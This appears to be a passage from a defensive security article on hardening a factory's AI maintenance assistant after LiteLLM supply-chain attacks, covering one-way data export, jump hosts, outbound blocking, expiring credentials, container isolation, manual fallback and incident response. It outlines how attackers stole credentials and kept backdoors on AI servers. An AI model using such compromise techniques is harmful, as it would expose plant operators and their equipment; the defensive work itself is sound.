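The main drawback is that somebody has to choose which sensors to export. If an engineer asks about a sensor that isn't on the list, the assistant can't answer until someone adds it. The one-minute delay hardly matters for a bearing temperature that has been climbing since Monday.

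The copy is also a new target. The agencies warn that collecting operational data in one place can help an attacker plan a more precise attack on the equipment. The factory should therefore export only the data the assistant uses and delete old copies. An attacker could still falsify the copied readings, but engineers can check them against the originals in the historian.

### Making the connection one-way

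An ordinary network connection carries replies back to the plant, even when the plant side opens it. An attacker who controls the receiving database could try to exploit a flaw in the plant program by sending it hostile replies. A data diode prevents this because its hardware has no return path.

It also makes the transfer more awkward, since the sender never learns whether anything arrived. A typical arrangement might work like this:

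1. A program in the plant collects the readings into numbered batches and adds a checksum to each.
2. It sends every batch through the diode twice, in case one copy is lost.
3. A receiving program discards duplicates and damaged batches, and reports any missing numbers.
4. A staging server checks that each batch contains only the expected sensors, records the transfer and loads the readings into the database.

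The last step corresponds to the "audited staging buffers" that CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend for data going to business networks. The original connector used OPC UA, a protocol that depends on requests and replies, so the factory would also need translation software on each side.

A plant where a wrong command could injure people probably justifies this expense. A firewall may adequately protect a small packaging line, as long as someone regularly checks the firewall's rules.

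### Jump hosts and separate logins

Engineers and equipment suppliers still need a way into the plant's network, and an attacker could use it too. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State, covers this in more detail than the December guidance. Zero trust means a user or machine gets no access just for being inside the network. Defenders assume an attacker has already broken in, so they check each request.

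The agencies strongly recommend a jump host, a well-protected computer in the industrial DMZ that all remote connections must pass through. An engineer logs in to the jump host with a password and a second proof of identity, then connects from there to the plant system. The jump host can record the session and admit a supplier only during an agreed maintenance window. An attacker who stole a remote-access password from the AI server could not get in with the password alone.

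CISA also advises against connecting the office's login system to the plant's. If the plant uses Active Directory, it should ideally have its own forest or domain, meaning a separate set of accounts and administrators. That way, an attacker who steals an office administrator's login from the AI server can't use it on an operator station.

Staff have to manage two accounts per person and remove both when someone leaves. A broken jump host or login service could also lock engineers out in an emergency. The agencies therefore call for documented emergency access, possibly through "break-glass" accounts that work for a limited time and leave a record. Jump hosts need patches sooner than most plant equipment because the separation depends on them.

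### Blocking outbound connections

The AI server only needs to contact the model provider, the internal package mirror, the copied database, and the company's own DNS and log servers, so the firewall can block its connections to anything else.

This rule would have blocked the normal route for sending out stolen data in both LiteLLM attacks and the agent-framework attack, because none of the stealers sent the data to a destination on this list. According to Cornelißen, the October stealer used a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

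The list of allowed destinations has to be narrow. Singh found that the October backdoor looked up its server's address in a file on GitHub, which many companies allow because their developers need it. An infected machine with access to GitHub could have read that address, though the firewall would still have blocked a connection to it. The March malware could also send stolen data out through GitHub.

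An outbound network rule should restrict destinations, not particular programs. On a LiteLLM gateway, one of three compromised AI servers that Microsoft (2026) investigated, the attacker's code tried to send out credentials with Python's web library, then with two command-line download tools, so blocking one program would not have been enough.

An attacker might still get some data out by sending stolen files to their own account at the platform's model provider, because that destination is on the approved list. Blocking all other destinations also creates work for staff. For example, Chroma can no longer download its default embedding model, so staff have to supply the files themselves.

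### Credentials that expire and allow little

The redesigned connector has a login that can only read the copied database. The framework has a virtual key with a monthly spending limit, which caps the bill if somebody steals the key. Microsoft recommends such limits and a separate key for each team.

Where possible, the credentials should expire within about an hour. Martin reports that in October the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the malicious upload. A one-hour token stolen at the start would have expired by then, but the hourly backdoor would have kept supplying new tokens from an infected server. Short lifetimes therefore help most after staff have disconnected the server.

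Narrow permissions limit the damage even while an attacker is still in the system. On cloud machines, the October stealer also requested the temporary credentials that the cloud service issues to the machine. If the factory's AI server has no permission to manage other machines, the attacker cannot use those credentials to take them over.

Permissions can't protect data that the compromised program needs. In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, the attacker found the gateway's database login in its environment variables and copied the tables of model settings and virtual keys. The gateway has to read those tables to work, so restricting its login would have protected only other data on the same database server.

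Expiring credentials also require a service to issue new ones. If that service fails, the assistant stops within the hour. This interruption is tolerable for an assistant but might not be for a controller, so the factory should be more cautious about very short credential lifetimes inside the plant.

### Containers with few privileges

The factory can run the gateway, framework, vector database and connector in separate containers, each under its own account without administrator rights. A malicious package in the framework would then not automatically have access to the gateway's environment variables.

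Administrators sometimes undo this separation by giving a container access to the Docker socket, the interface through which programs control Docker. Microsoft describes an attack on Kestra, a server that runs automated workflows, in which the attacker used the socket to read other containers' environment variables. None of the assistant's containers needs access to the socket.

Making a container's files read-only can also stop an attacker from making permanent changes to them. In another of Microsoft's cases, an attacker modified RAGFlow, a program that answers questions from documents, so that it copied every model provider key an administrator entered. Read-only application files would have blocked that change, but they would not help if a malicious package was already in the container's image.

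This is less convenient for staff, because programs need a separate place for temporary files and faults take longer to diagnose. Containers on one machine also share the operating system's kernel, its central component, and a kernel flaw can let an attacker escape from a container. A separate virtual machine for the connector would be a stronger barrier.

### Working without the assistant

The factory can disconnect a compromised assistant quickly only if its engineers can work without it. They need searchable copies of the manuals on another machine and access to the historian's ordinary charts.

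Staff also need practice working without the assistant. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually, and suggest training them to check its output with other sensors or their own senses. The factory could have engineers diagnose a few faults each month without the assistant, using a handheld vibration meter to check pump 12. These exercises take some working time, but they also help the factory check whether the assistant is giving good advice.

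An AI system that controls equipment needs a more elaborate fallback. The agencies recommend a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. For example, a pump's controller could be programmed to run the pump at a fixed speed whenever the AI stops sending valid values.

### What the agencies ask of operators and vendors

CISA and ASD's ACSC first ask whether the operator needs AI at all. An established technique may be enough, such as an alarm that sounds when a bearing temperature rises for three days in a row. NSA (2025), one of the seven partner agencies, summarises the advice as using AI only where its benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

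If the operator goes ahead, the agencies recommend first testing the system away from production and putting its network connections through the usual approval process. They also recommend logging its activity under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines, which would let staff tell the assistant's queries from an engineer's after a break-in.

The agencies advise operators to demand the following from vendors of industrial equipment:

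- a contract that sets out the product's AI features
- an SBOM, and information about where the product's AI models come from and who hosts them
- a warning if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- a policy on how the vendor may use the plant's data
- conditions under which the operator can switch AI features on or off

They also suggest asking whether the product can run on the operator's premises or without constant internet access. If a product stops working when it loses its connection to the vendor's cloud, the operator can't easily block outbound traffic. The off switch should also work from outside the AI software, because an attacker who controls that software might turn a disabled feature back on.

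Buyers of older equipment may not get all this. CISA notes that these products rarely have an SBOM and suggests judging the vendor partly by how it handles vulnerabilities. The factory built its own assistant, so it has to provide these things itself.

Some of the advice is precise enough to put into a work order, while other parts leave the hardest decision to the operator.

| Advice | Guidance | What the factory still has to decide |
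|---|---|---|
| Use a jump host as the only remote entrance | April 2026 | Who may use it, and when |
| Separate office and plant logins | April 2026 | How to manage two accounts per person |
| Review the incident plan every quarter and test it every year | April 2026 | Which attacks to rehearse |
| Send data out without lasting access to the plant | December 2025 | Which readings to send, and whether a firewall is enough |
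| Limit AI control of equipment without a person involved | December 2025 | Which actions need approval |
| Return to non-AI systems when performance or safety falls below a threshold | December 2025 | The threshold |

The gaps in the December guidance are understandable, because a single threshold would hardly suit both a water pump and a chemical reactor. But an operator could follow the guidance and still set thresholds too loose to be effective. The guidance is also voluntary, so compliance may not be checked.

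### When AI has to act on the process

One-way export rules out any system on the business network that adjusts equipment. For example, a program that saves energy by changing pump speeds every few minutes has to send the new speeds back to the industrial network.

The maintenance assistant loses nothing, because it only gives advice. For a setting that changes once or twice a day, an engineer can read the recommendation and enter it by hand. This keeps the business network out of the control loop, but the engineer has to check the number before entering it.

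To make faster adjustments, the factory could run a small predictive model inside the plant, next to the controller, so that the model doesn't depend on the business network. An attacker would then have to get in through the model's software or its updates.

Another option is a return channel that accepts only one number, such as a target pump speed. Suppose a pump normally runs at 50 Hz, and its controller accepts values from 40 to 60 Hz but changes the speed by at most 1 Hz every ten minutes. An attacker who controlled the AI would need 100 minutes to push the pump to its upper limit, giving operators time to notice. The limits have to be in the controller, where the attacker can't edit them from the AI server.

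A return channel removes some of the protection that one-way export provides, and engineers have to know the process well enough to choose safe limits. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The objection is therefore sound for optimisation programs, and their owners have to weigh the savings against the extra route into the plant.

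### Updating an isolated system

Isolation also makes updates harder. If a plant machine can't download a patch, someone may bring it in on a USB stick, which can also carry malware. CISA calls removable media a significant route for attackers and warns against buying equipment that relies on isolation alone for its security.

A staging server in the industrial DMZ removes most of the need to carry files in by hand. CISA recommends one for security software that would otherwise need a connection to its vendor. The server downloads the updates and pushes them into the plant. The factory could handle other updates the same way, holding them on the server for checks and a waiting period. Because the staging server creates an inbound route, it should accept files only from named suppliers, and the AI server should have no access to it.

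Checking a supplier's signature is necessary but not enough, because LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious October release. Updates will reach a disconnected machine later than a connected one. That delay matters less when few attackers can reach the machine, but it is a real drawback if the plant has left other routes to it open.

### Responding to a compromise

Suppose the factory discovers that its gateway installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 in October. Staff should first disconnect the AI server from the network, without shutting it down or deleting anything. Disconnecting the server stops the backdoor from receiving commands, and leaving it running preserves evidence in its memory.

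They should then look for the same version elsewhere. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise*, which gives advice on the March attack, lists developers' computers, build servers, containers and production servers as places to check. Any machine that installed that version needs the same treatment.

Whether to disconnect the plant as well depends on the design. With the original assistant, staff should close the historian's connection to the business network at once and examine the historian's logs. With a data diode, they can stop loading new readings and leave the plant running, unless there are signs of an attack by another route.

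CISA advises deciding beforehand when to disconnect systems and naming the people who may do it. A break-in on the network that runs the safety system may justify stopping production, while a compromise of an isolated engineering workstation may not. Disconnecting a plant carelessly can itself cause a shutdown or an accident, so process engineers have to take part in the decision.

Next, staff should use a clean machine to revoke every credential the server could have used. NetSPI advises treating all of them as stolen, including those in settings files and Kubernetes.

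| Credential | What to do besides replacing it |
|---|---|
| Model providers' keys | Check the accounts for unexplained use |
| The gateway's master key and virtual keys | Issue a new virtual key to every application |
| Database logins | Look for accounts the attacker may have added |
| Cloud logins and machine roles | End active sessions, because issued tokens may keep working |
| SSH keys | Remove the old keys from every machine that accepts them |
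| GitHub, build and publishing tokens | Review recent changes to code, build jobs and packages |
| Historian certificate, in the original design | Revoke it at the historian |

The gateway's logs can also contain secrets. Markovic (2026) reports in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* that LiteLLM had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, include a user's GitHub token in a response. If a gateway records full responses, anyone who can read its logs can take such a token.

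After the October attack, LiteLLM assumed that the attacker had taken every key and token in the company. According to Jensen and Wang, it removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation and began revoking every token, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had reached. A factory with separate office and plant logins could do the same with its office accounts without locking operators out of their screens.

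Staff should cancel the old keys within hours, but put the new ones only on a rebuilt server, where the backdoor cannot steal them.

Uninstalling the package would not make the old server safe, because staff could search for what else the attacker had installed but never be sure they had found everything. Aviatrix warns that removing the March version with pip was not enough, because administrators also had to find and delete its startup hook. That version also installed a backdoor outside the package. In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, the attacker added an SSH key for later access and disguised programs as ordinary system services.

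It is safer to build a new server from a clean image, using a lock file from before the attack. Staff should reload the manuals from the original documents, because the attacker may have altered passages in the vector database. They should also replace any copied readings the attacker could have changed. Wiz identified LiteLLM 1.106.2 as the latest safe version at the time, but installing it on the infected server would not have been enough.

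Finally, staff have to find out what the attacker did while the server was still connected. Logs on the server may be incomplete. According to an early account from LiteLLM that Markovic cites, the October attacker deleted records of the build jobs, which limited what investigators could see. The factory should therefore copy the server's logs to another machine as they are written, using an account that doesn't let the AI server delete the copies.

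If the logs contain signs that the attacker reached the plant, engineers should compare the program running in each controller with a trusted backup. CISA recommends keeping licensed engineering software on site so that engineers can check and restore controllers quickly. Checking and restoring work only if someone made the backups before the attack and tested that they can be restored.
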